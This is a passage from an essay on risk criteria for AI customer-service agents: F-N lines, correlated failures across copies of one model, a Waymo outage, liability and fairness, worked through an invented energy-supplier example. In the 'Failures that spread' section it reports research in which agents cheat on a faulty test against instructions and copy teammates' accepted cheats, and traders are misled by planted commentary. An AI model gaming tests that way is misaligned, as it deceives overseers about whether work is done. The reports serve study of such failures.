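The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Some variation makes sense, because different activities benefit society differently. When the Dutch authorities tried their limit for industrial plants on Schiphol airport, the airport greatly exceeded it, and Spouge and Skjong conclude that the limit was wrong for an airport. But the three limits for industrial plants also differ by a factor of 1,000, although the plants presumably bring similar benefits. A company that wants a limit for its agent can't simply copy one from another industry.

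### The faulty update against both slopes

Suppose the energy supplier decides to tolerate events that wrong ten or more customers once a year (another invented figure). With a slope of −1, the limit for 2,000 customers is

F(2,000) = 10 ÷ 2,000 = 1 ÷ 200

and with a slope of −2 it is

F(2,000) = 100 ÷ 2,000² = 1 ÷ 40,000

The faulty update happens once in 20 years, so it is 10 times too frequent for the neutral line and 2,000 times too frequent for the averse one. Both lines start at ten customers, as the Dutch limit starts at ten deaths, so they don't cover the scattered errors. The company needs one of the other criteria for those errors.

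The company could never show that faulty updates happen less than once in 40,000 years, but it can much more easily limit how many customers each one wrongs. An event that happens once in 20 years may wrong up to 200 customers under the neutral line and 44 under the averse one. If the company, like Nubank, gives each new version to 5% of its customers first and notices the fault within a day, the update wrongs 100 customers instead of 2,000. At 2%, it wrongs 40 and passes both tests. The £20,000 daily cap on refunds similarly stops a run of mistaken £300 refunds after 66 customers. A gradual release won't catch a fault that appears only in the first cold week of winter, when everybody already has the new version.

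The company also has to define an event. A fault that wrongs 50 customers a day for 40 days could count as one event with 2,000 victims or as 40 events with 50 each. Under the neutral line, the fault is 10 times the limit either way. Under the averse line, splitting it into 40 events reduces it from 2,000 times the limit to 50 times. If the company counts all the harm from a fault before somebody corrects it as one event, it can't make the fault look less serious by splitting it.

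### Two checks that share a cause

A company might hope to prevent large events by adding a second check. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss one dangerous action in 100 million. Engineers distrust this multiplication because two units that share a power supply or a design mistake, for example, can fail together. They call this a common-cause failure.

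The usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, devised by the reliability engineer Karl Fleming. It splits each unit's failures into a fraction β that comes from a shared cause and disables every unit at once, and a remainder that is independent. For two checks that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of failures share a cause, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in 100 million. The pair therefore fails about 1,000 times as often as simple multiplication suggests. A third check would hardly help, because the shared cause would make it fail too. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical β of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and a higher one for units that share their surroundings, design or maintenance, but two AI agents can share far more than such units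 do.

### Copies of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often agents fail together. The researchers ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored both agents with a conventional program. When both agents ran the same small model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. If the two fail equally often, about 95% of each one's failures are shared. Some of this overlap could come from inherited mistakes, because the second agent works from the first one's output. But the overlap fell significantly when the researchers put a different model in the second position. Choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce the overlap significantly further.

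Copies of the same model also gain little reliability from voting. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%.

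An energy supplier that has a second copy of its agent review each cancellation should therefore expect the copy to approve most of the mistaken ones.

### Different models

Mixing models makes simultaneous failures less likely, but the models' errors are still far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

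Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because all the firms were hiring for the same job and some applicants were weaker. Still, if one model misjudges an applicant, that applicant has a poor chance of finding a firm whose model judges them correctly.

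Software engineers have known about this problem since 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the entry test and then ran on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The 48 programs came from at most 23 models, so most had the same model as at least one other program and differed from it only in language. But programs from different companies' systems also failed together. Among the 158 pairs from different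 agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Many of the failures had one cause. The program had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but agents from different companies computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and groups of three on 131, and the worst group failed on 419, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. This is a good argument for voting when one of the models may be much worse than the rest. Tunctürk and colleagues, whose vote among three models did not clearly beat the best single model, add that extra models cannot help if the software that counts the votes fails or if an earlier agent gives all three models the same wrong page.

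Correlation between models may increase as they become more capable. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of these remaining parts by only about half. Seven models give only 21 pairs to compare, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger samples.

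*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests a way to choose models that fail differently. The study compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts in pairs. If two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. The study then measured shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167, and pairs with the least similar scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failures. A company could use the compression test to shortlist a second model, but even the least similar pairs shared more failures than expected by chance.

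Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, translate such findings into a beta factor. They start from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, which earlier researchers had found to be worth about two independent votes. If each judge misses 10% of faults, this implies a β of about 0.46, while the range expected under IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics is 0.005 to 0.05. The table shows what different values of β would mean for the two checks that each fail once in 10,000.

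| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | Where the fraction comes from | Both checks fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 100 million |
| 1% | Well-designed equipment, low end | 1 million |
| 10% | Well-designed equipment, high end | 100,000 |
| 46% | AI judges from seven model families | 22,000 |
| 95% | Two copies of one small model | 10,500 |

The figures in the last two rows are rough. Ghanem and Al-Bander call theirs indicative because the judges were grading text rather than auditing anything. Both fractions also come from tasks that models fail fairly often, and nobody seems to have measured the shared fraction for failures as rare as one in 10,000. Even so, a company that multiplies the error rates of two AI checks could easily be wrong by a factor of several thousand. The conventional program that blocks cancellations for listed customers has much less in common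 with the agent, although both could rely on the same outdated list.

### Failures that spread

Agents with no fault in common can fail together because they read the same false information. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of a single model and traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the true value in markets with more AI traders. The researchers then gave every agent commentary with the false claim that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders. This was a severe test because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate.

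Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% when the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12%. Rejecting bad work was less effective. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of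 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it.

The behaviour isn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, so the figures may not apply to customer service.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit at once, so it doesn't describe failures that spread. When failures spread, N depends on how long they continue before somebody intervenes. The energy supplier's agents don't normally see each other's conversations, but if the company gave them a library of past cases to imitate, one wrongly approved refund could become a precedent for hundreds. A clerk should therefore check each case before it goes into the library.

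### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo suspended its service in the city. It later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

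Asking a person for help is a sensible fallback for one car at one broken traffic light. It failed here because the same problem affected the whole fleet at once, and every car relied on the same group of people. Waymo's safety record is based on its crash rate per million miles, which hardly reflects an event in which cars stand still.

The energy supplier has the same weakness. Its agent hands over to staff when a customer reports a loss of heat or power, and in a regional power cut thousands of customers would report one within an hour. Testing the handover one conversation at a time would not reveal that staff could get more handovers than they can take. The company should work out how many they can take in an hour, and decide in advance whom they will help first.

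### Is one large event worse than many small ones?

Critics of F-N lines think regulators shouldn't treat large accidents as a special case. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise the expected "disutility", or average harm, from accidents.

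Under the energy supplier's neutral line, an agent can fail even though it wrongs fewer customers in total than one that passes, because the test depends on a system's worst point relative to the line. Suppose that one agent wrongs 2,000 customers once in 150 years and otherwise makes no mistakes. It fails because the limit is once in 200 years, although it wrongs only about 13 customers a year on average. A second agent has 0.9 events a year that wrong 10 customers, 0.09 that wrong 100 and 0.01 that wrong 1,000. This agent wrongs 28 customers a year on average, but it passes because it touches the line at three points without crossing it.

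A fixed line is also harder for larger operators to meet. If two suppliers each have an independent 1 in 200 chance a year of wronging 2,000 customers, both pass. If they merge and change nothing else, the combined company has such an event about once in 100 years and fails. Spouge and Skjong similarly argue that a strict limit for large ships could lead operators to replace them with several small ones and increase the total risk. A regulator can scale the line to the size of the activity, as a British committee did for ports using the tonnage of hazardous cargo, but then has to justify the scale.

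Public support for size aversion is weaker than people's reactions to accidents suggest. People react more strongly to one accident with 100 deaths than to 100 accidents with one death each. But Spouge and Skjong cite surveys in which the public did not want large accidents to count for more, once the researchers had separated size from blame and lack of control.

On the other side, *Societal risk criteria*, an article from TÜV Rheinland's consulting business, points out that some companies never recover from a major accident, and that a steep line favours designs that cannot cause one. San Francisco also shows that help adequate for scattered failures runs out when they all happen at once. If 2,000 wronged customers phone the energy supplier at the same time and 20 clerks each handle six calls an hour, the last customer waits nearly 17 hours, whereas the same number of calls scattered over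 20 years would cause no queue.

This is a reason to count the extra harm, which doesn't require a steeper line. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) gives the example of ten pumps destroyed at once, which may cost a plant more than ten new pumps because production suffers. An analyst can include that cost in the estimate. For the energy supplier, if one wrong action in 200 still cuts off a dependent customer, the faulty update causes ten cut-offs in a day. Suppose engineers can't reach everyone that night, and the chance of death per cut-off rises from 1% to 5%. The update then causes 0.5 expected deaths each time it happens, or 0.025 a year. That is five times as many as the scattered errors cause, so the update is already worse when judged by average harm.

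A slope of −2 goes much further, giving each victim of the 2,000-customer event 200 times the weight of a victim in an event that wrongs ten customers. Nothing in the example justifies so large a factor, unless the event would destroy the company and leave 400,000 people looking for a new supplier. Evans and Verlander therefore have the better argument where someone can estimate how harm grows with the size of the event, but an F-N line is still useful as a warning where nobody can. Spouge and Skjong recommend treating F-N lines as guidelines that indicate where to look for improvements, not as proof that a risk is unacceptable.

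### Records that would measure the dependence

The energy supplier can check its own logs for clustering. If errors are independent, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The agent averages 0.27 errors a day, so the variance should also be about 0.27. If the variance of the daily counts over a year is more than about 1.15 times the mean, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, and the errors probably come in batches.

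*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a "coincident-failure ratio" for a check on the agent. The ratio is the rate at which the checker misses the agent's own errors divided by the rate at which it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the checker fail independently. If the checker misses 10% of planted errors and 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and the company would need about 62 errors of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many of the agent's own errors would take about seven months, assuming that complaints or audits reveal them. Difficult test conversations would produce them sooner.

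Neither method can measure an event that happens once in 20 years, so companies would have to share records. A useful register would list the time of each incident, the model and its version, the other software involved, the cause and the number of people affected. It would also have to list the agents that did not fail, which public registers leave out. Researchers could then compare how often two agents fail in the same hour when they share a model, when they share only a supplier, and when they share neither.

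If agents on the same model failed together no more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, regulators could judge each company separately. If they failed together 50 times as often, it would make more sense to treat all the agents on that model as one installation with its own F-N curve. Suppose 50 suppliers use the same model, and a faulty version wrongs 2,000 customers of each supplier in a day. That would be 100,000 people in total, but no single supplier's F-N curve would show a failure of that size.

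Evidence also accumulates more slowly when suppliers share a model. A hundred suppliers with independent agents would together experience about five such events a year. If all hundred rely on one model and its updates cause the events, they will probably all see none for years, and their combined record will be little more useful for predicting the effect of the next update than a single supplier's record.

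## Does it matter who bears the risk and who chose it?

Regulators could learn from a shared register of incidents how often agents fail and how many people each failure harms, but they would still have to decide whether it matters who those people are. In the invented example, the dependent customers bear all of the agent's risk of death. Unlike skiers, who choose to risk their lives, none of these customers asked for an agent.

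### Starr's factor of 1,000

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it themselves. He assumed that society finds acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial and error, so he could infer what people accept from accident records. He estimated the risk of death and the monetary benefit for several activities, then drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

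Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. His involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best fit had involuntary risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Two such curves must cross. If B₀ is the benefit at which they do, then at any other benefit B

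voluntary risk ÷ involuntary risk = (B₀ ÷ B)^4.2

The ratio is about 1,000 when the benefit is a fifth of B₀, but only 18 when it is half of B₀. Above B₀, the curves imply that people would accept more risk from activities they had not chosen than from those they had. Otway and Cohen did not believe this. They fitted the curves to test Starr's result, and warned that moving a single point could change them greatly. For example, Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and control seem to matter, but considered any numerical ratio speculative.

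Starr's method also assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with. A dependent customer may stay with the energy supplier only because she doesn't know that its agent can cancel her engineer's visit.

### Asking people directly

In *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, familiar and dreaded it was.

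Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. In the original study, half of all judgements were that an activity should be safer, which counts against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance. By 2013 the share had fallen to 26%, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer.

Whether a risk is voluntary is hard to separate from its other characteristics. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that people tend to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too. When Starr compared voluntary risks with involuntary ones, he was therefore also comparing risks that differ in how well people understand them and how much they can influence them.

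In 1978, perceived risk had almost no correlation with how voluntary an activity was (0.08) but a fairly strong one with dread (0.64). In 2013, after Fox-Glassman and Weber allowed for the other characteristics, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added about 10 points to perceived risk, for which the highest score was 77 (handguns). Dread no longer had a clear effect of its own. With only 30 activities and closely linked ratings, neither result reliably shows which characteristic matters most.

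The ratings fall into two broad groups, which researchers call "dread" and "unknown" risk. In 2013, these two factors explained about 60% of the differences in perceived risk but only about 21% of the differences in acceptable risk. People gave higher scores to better-known risks, contrary to what one might expect.

The table shows some of the 2013 answers. Each range in the last column covers the averages of two groups, one that had first judged risks and one that had first judged benefits. A figure below 1 means the activity could be riskier.

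| Activity | Involuntary (1 to 7) | Dread (1 to 7) | Times safer it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.1 to 12.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Electric power | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

The last column doesn't rise from top to bottom, as it would if choice alone decided what people accept. Skiing has the highest figure. This doesn't refute Starr, because he measured deaths per hour of exposure and these participants judged each activity as a whole. The groups were also small. Still, participants rated driving and flying as more voluntary than involuntary, although both are on Starr's involuntary curve.

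An experiment could separate the effects of choice and control. The energy supplier could describe the same agent, with the same risk, to a random sample of customers. Half would read that they had chosen the agent and half that the company had assigned it to them. Within each half, some would read that they could switch to a clerk at any time and others that they couldn't. With about 390 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%.

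The company can act without the answer, because a phone line to a clerk gives customers both choice and control. But how people feel about a risk doesn't settle whether it is right to impose it. Slovic and colleagues found that dread best predicts whether the public wants strict regulation, while experts judge riskiness mainly by expected deaths per year. Both the experts' approach and the objections to it have a long history in ethics.

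### A customer who cannot reach a human

Suppose a woman whose breathing machine runs on mains power reports a fault. The energy supplier has closed its phone lines, so she can talk only to the agent. When clerks did the work, each customer who relied on such a machine had a 0.75 in a million chance per year of dying from a wrongful cut-off. With the agent, that chance is 1.25 in a million, which moves her risk from just below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable to just above it.

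The average risk across all customers, 1.25 in 100 million, is close to the strictest target Starr proposed for nuclear power, which was 1 in 100 million according to Khlaaf and Myers West. The company gains £2 million a year from the agent after running costs.

Someone who thinks that only total harm and benefit count would probably approve. The agent's 0.002 extra deaths a year count as only £4,000. The company could avoid them by having clerks handle the 10,000 conversations a year with dependent customers, but at £3 per conversation, this would reduce its savings by £30,000. That is £15 million per death prevented, and a health service could save several lives with the same money. This view has the merit of giving every death equal weight.

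Starr did not think that democracies value harm only in this way. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a second scale of his, on which one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. A society that uses this scale has a reason to avoid concentrating harm on a few people, even when the total is no larger.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, a cyclist can accept some danger from delivery vans because she also receives deliveries. Contractualist philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rules that allow the risk. They compare the exposed person's complaint with the complaint that any other individual would have under the alternative, without adding small complaints together.

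These views conflict on the energy supplier's figures. If clerks handled every conversation with a dependent customer and the company passed on the cost, each customer would pay 7.5p a year. The woman's additional risk is 0.5 in a million, worth about £1 a year at £2 million per death. A contractualist would want the clerks, because her £1 outweighs the 7.5p paid by any other individual. Someone who compares totals would not, because 400,000 payments of 7.5p come to £30,000, while the additional risk to 4,000 people comes to £4,000.

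The contractualist answer depends on when the person at risk makes her complaint. Before anything goes wrong, she can complain only of a tiny risk. If we wait until somebody has died, the complaint is overwhelming, but it would also rule out most everyday activities and the old service, where clerks made fatal mistakes too. Judging beforehand is more workable, but the answer then depends on probabilities that the company hardly knows.

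Under Hansson's condition, it also matters what the company does with the wages. If it keeps the £2 million, the woman may get nothing for bearing the risk. If it divided the money among all its customers, she would get £5 a year in return for a risk valued at £1, and the arrangement might be to her advantage even without a clerk. If 5% of cut-offs were fatal instead of 1%, her additional risk would be valued at £5, which would cancel the advantage.

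The company might reply that the agent will improve, but the woman benefits only if she is still a customer when it does. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) consider the same argument about future improvement in automated cars, and call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to more danger so that later ones will be safer.

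Others hold that consent or compensation can make a risk acceptable. A customer's decision to stay with the supplier is poor evidence that she consents, because she would have to know about the risk and have another way to get help. A payment large enough to win her agreement would be more convincing, but poorer customers would be more likely to accept a small one. Compensation afterwards can fully make up for a mistaken charge, but it cannot compensate someone who has died.

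Consent and compensation are a reasonable basis for accepting errors involving money, but Hansson's condition is better for cut-offs, because the company knows in advance which customers could die and can protect them cheaply.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong

The company's own share of the risk depends partly on the law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about wrong information from a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada then refused the partial refund.

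Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

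Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) regards the ruling as a small step from older law about pre-programmed tools. It leaves companies some defences. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could protect a company. Because the claim depended on a lack of reasonable care, an energy supplier that had tested its agent thoroughly could argue that one error in 10,000 conversations was not negligent.

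Moffatt had a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months, and got a decision 15 months after the flights. Few customers would do that for a few hundred pounds. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors a year, each costing a customer £300, and one in ten of those customers recovers the money. The company would pay £3,000 a year and its customers £27,000. A company that counted only the claims it paid would greatly underestimate the harm.

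The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer whose defective product kills or injures someone is liable even if it wasn't negligent. The directive also covers damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore not cover Moffatt's claim or a mistaken charge by the energy supplier's agent. It could cover a cut-off that put a customer in hospital, if the family could establish that the agent was defective. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so lawyers may dispute how far it covers bad advice.

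The company may not be able to pass its losses on. If its contract limits the model supplier's liability to a year's fees, and its own insurance excludes harm from AI, it has to cover the rest itself. It should check both documents before it accepts the risk, because a large claim could otherwise leave it unable to compensate the people it has harmed.

### Separate limits, a way out and automatic refunds

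The energy supplier can protect dependent customers by setting a separate limit for them, such as the staff's rate of 0.3 cut-offs a year. Some of these customers may need an even stricter limit. Suppose that 100 of the 4,000 use breathing machines and account for half of the expected deaths (invented figures). Their risk would be 25 in a million, 20 times the average for the group. The company should at least set a separate limit for any group that it can identify and protect at little cost. It could keep dividing customers until each had their own limit, but there is no point in doing so where it can't estimate the risk or treat people differently.

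Customers may expect more than the old level of safety. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate automated cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about 100 times as safe. Dividing the staff's 0.3 cut-offs a year by these factors gives limits of about 0.07 and 0.003. The target for the blocking program was stricter than both, at 0.002. People may judge cars and customer service differently.

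Being able to reach a human also helps dependent customers whom the company has failed to identify. This option should therefore be open to everyone, with a faster queue for callers who report a medical need.

The company also needs to know who has stopped asking for help. *Risky Business*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, notes that road accidents killed about three times as many children in 1922 as when it was written. It attributes the fall to parents keeping children indoors because the streets seem so dangerous, not to safer streets. Cut-offs could fall in the same way if dependent customers gave up on the agent and waited in the cold for a relative to visit. The company should phone a sample of customers who abandon a conversation.

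Compensation works best when customers don't have to claim it. The company could search its logs for errors and refund the affected customers, with a fixed payment for the trouble. It would then pay for all 100 errors instead of ten, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them.

### What other customers would pay

All of these measures cost money, and other customers may end up paying for them. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that spending to reduce risk is likely to be extravagant when the people at risk don't share the cost. Dependent customers have good reason to ask for a clerk at all hours if somebody else pays.

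In the example, clerks for dependent customers would cost £30,000 a year and full refunds at most another £30,000, which together come to only 15p per customer. If a fifth of all conversations went to clerks because customers preferred them, the company would lose £600,000 of its savings, or £1.50 per customer, but it would still be £1.4 million better off than before it had the agent. Wrong actions would also rise by about ten a year, because clerks make more mistakes overall than the agent.

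The objection is stronger when most of the users are vulnerable. If an agency uses an agent to schedule nurses' visits to seriously ill patients, nearly everyone needs the stricter limit and the quick route to a human, and little of the saving may remain. The agency might do more good by using the agent with fewer protections and spending the money saved on more nurses. It could justify this to its patients because they would get the extra visits as well as bear the risk. The energy supplier can't make that argument to its customers if it keeps the £2 million.
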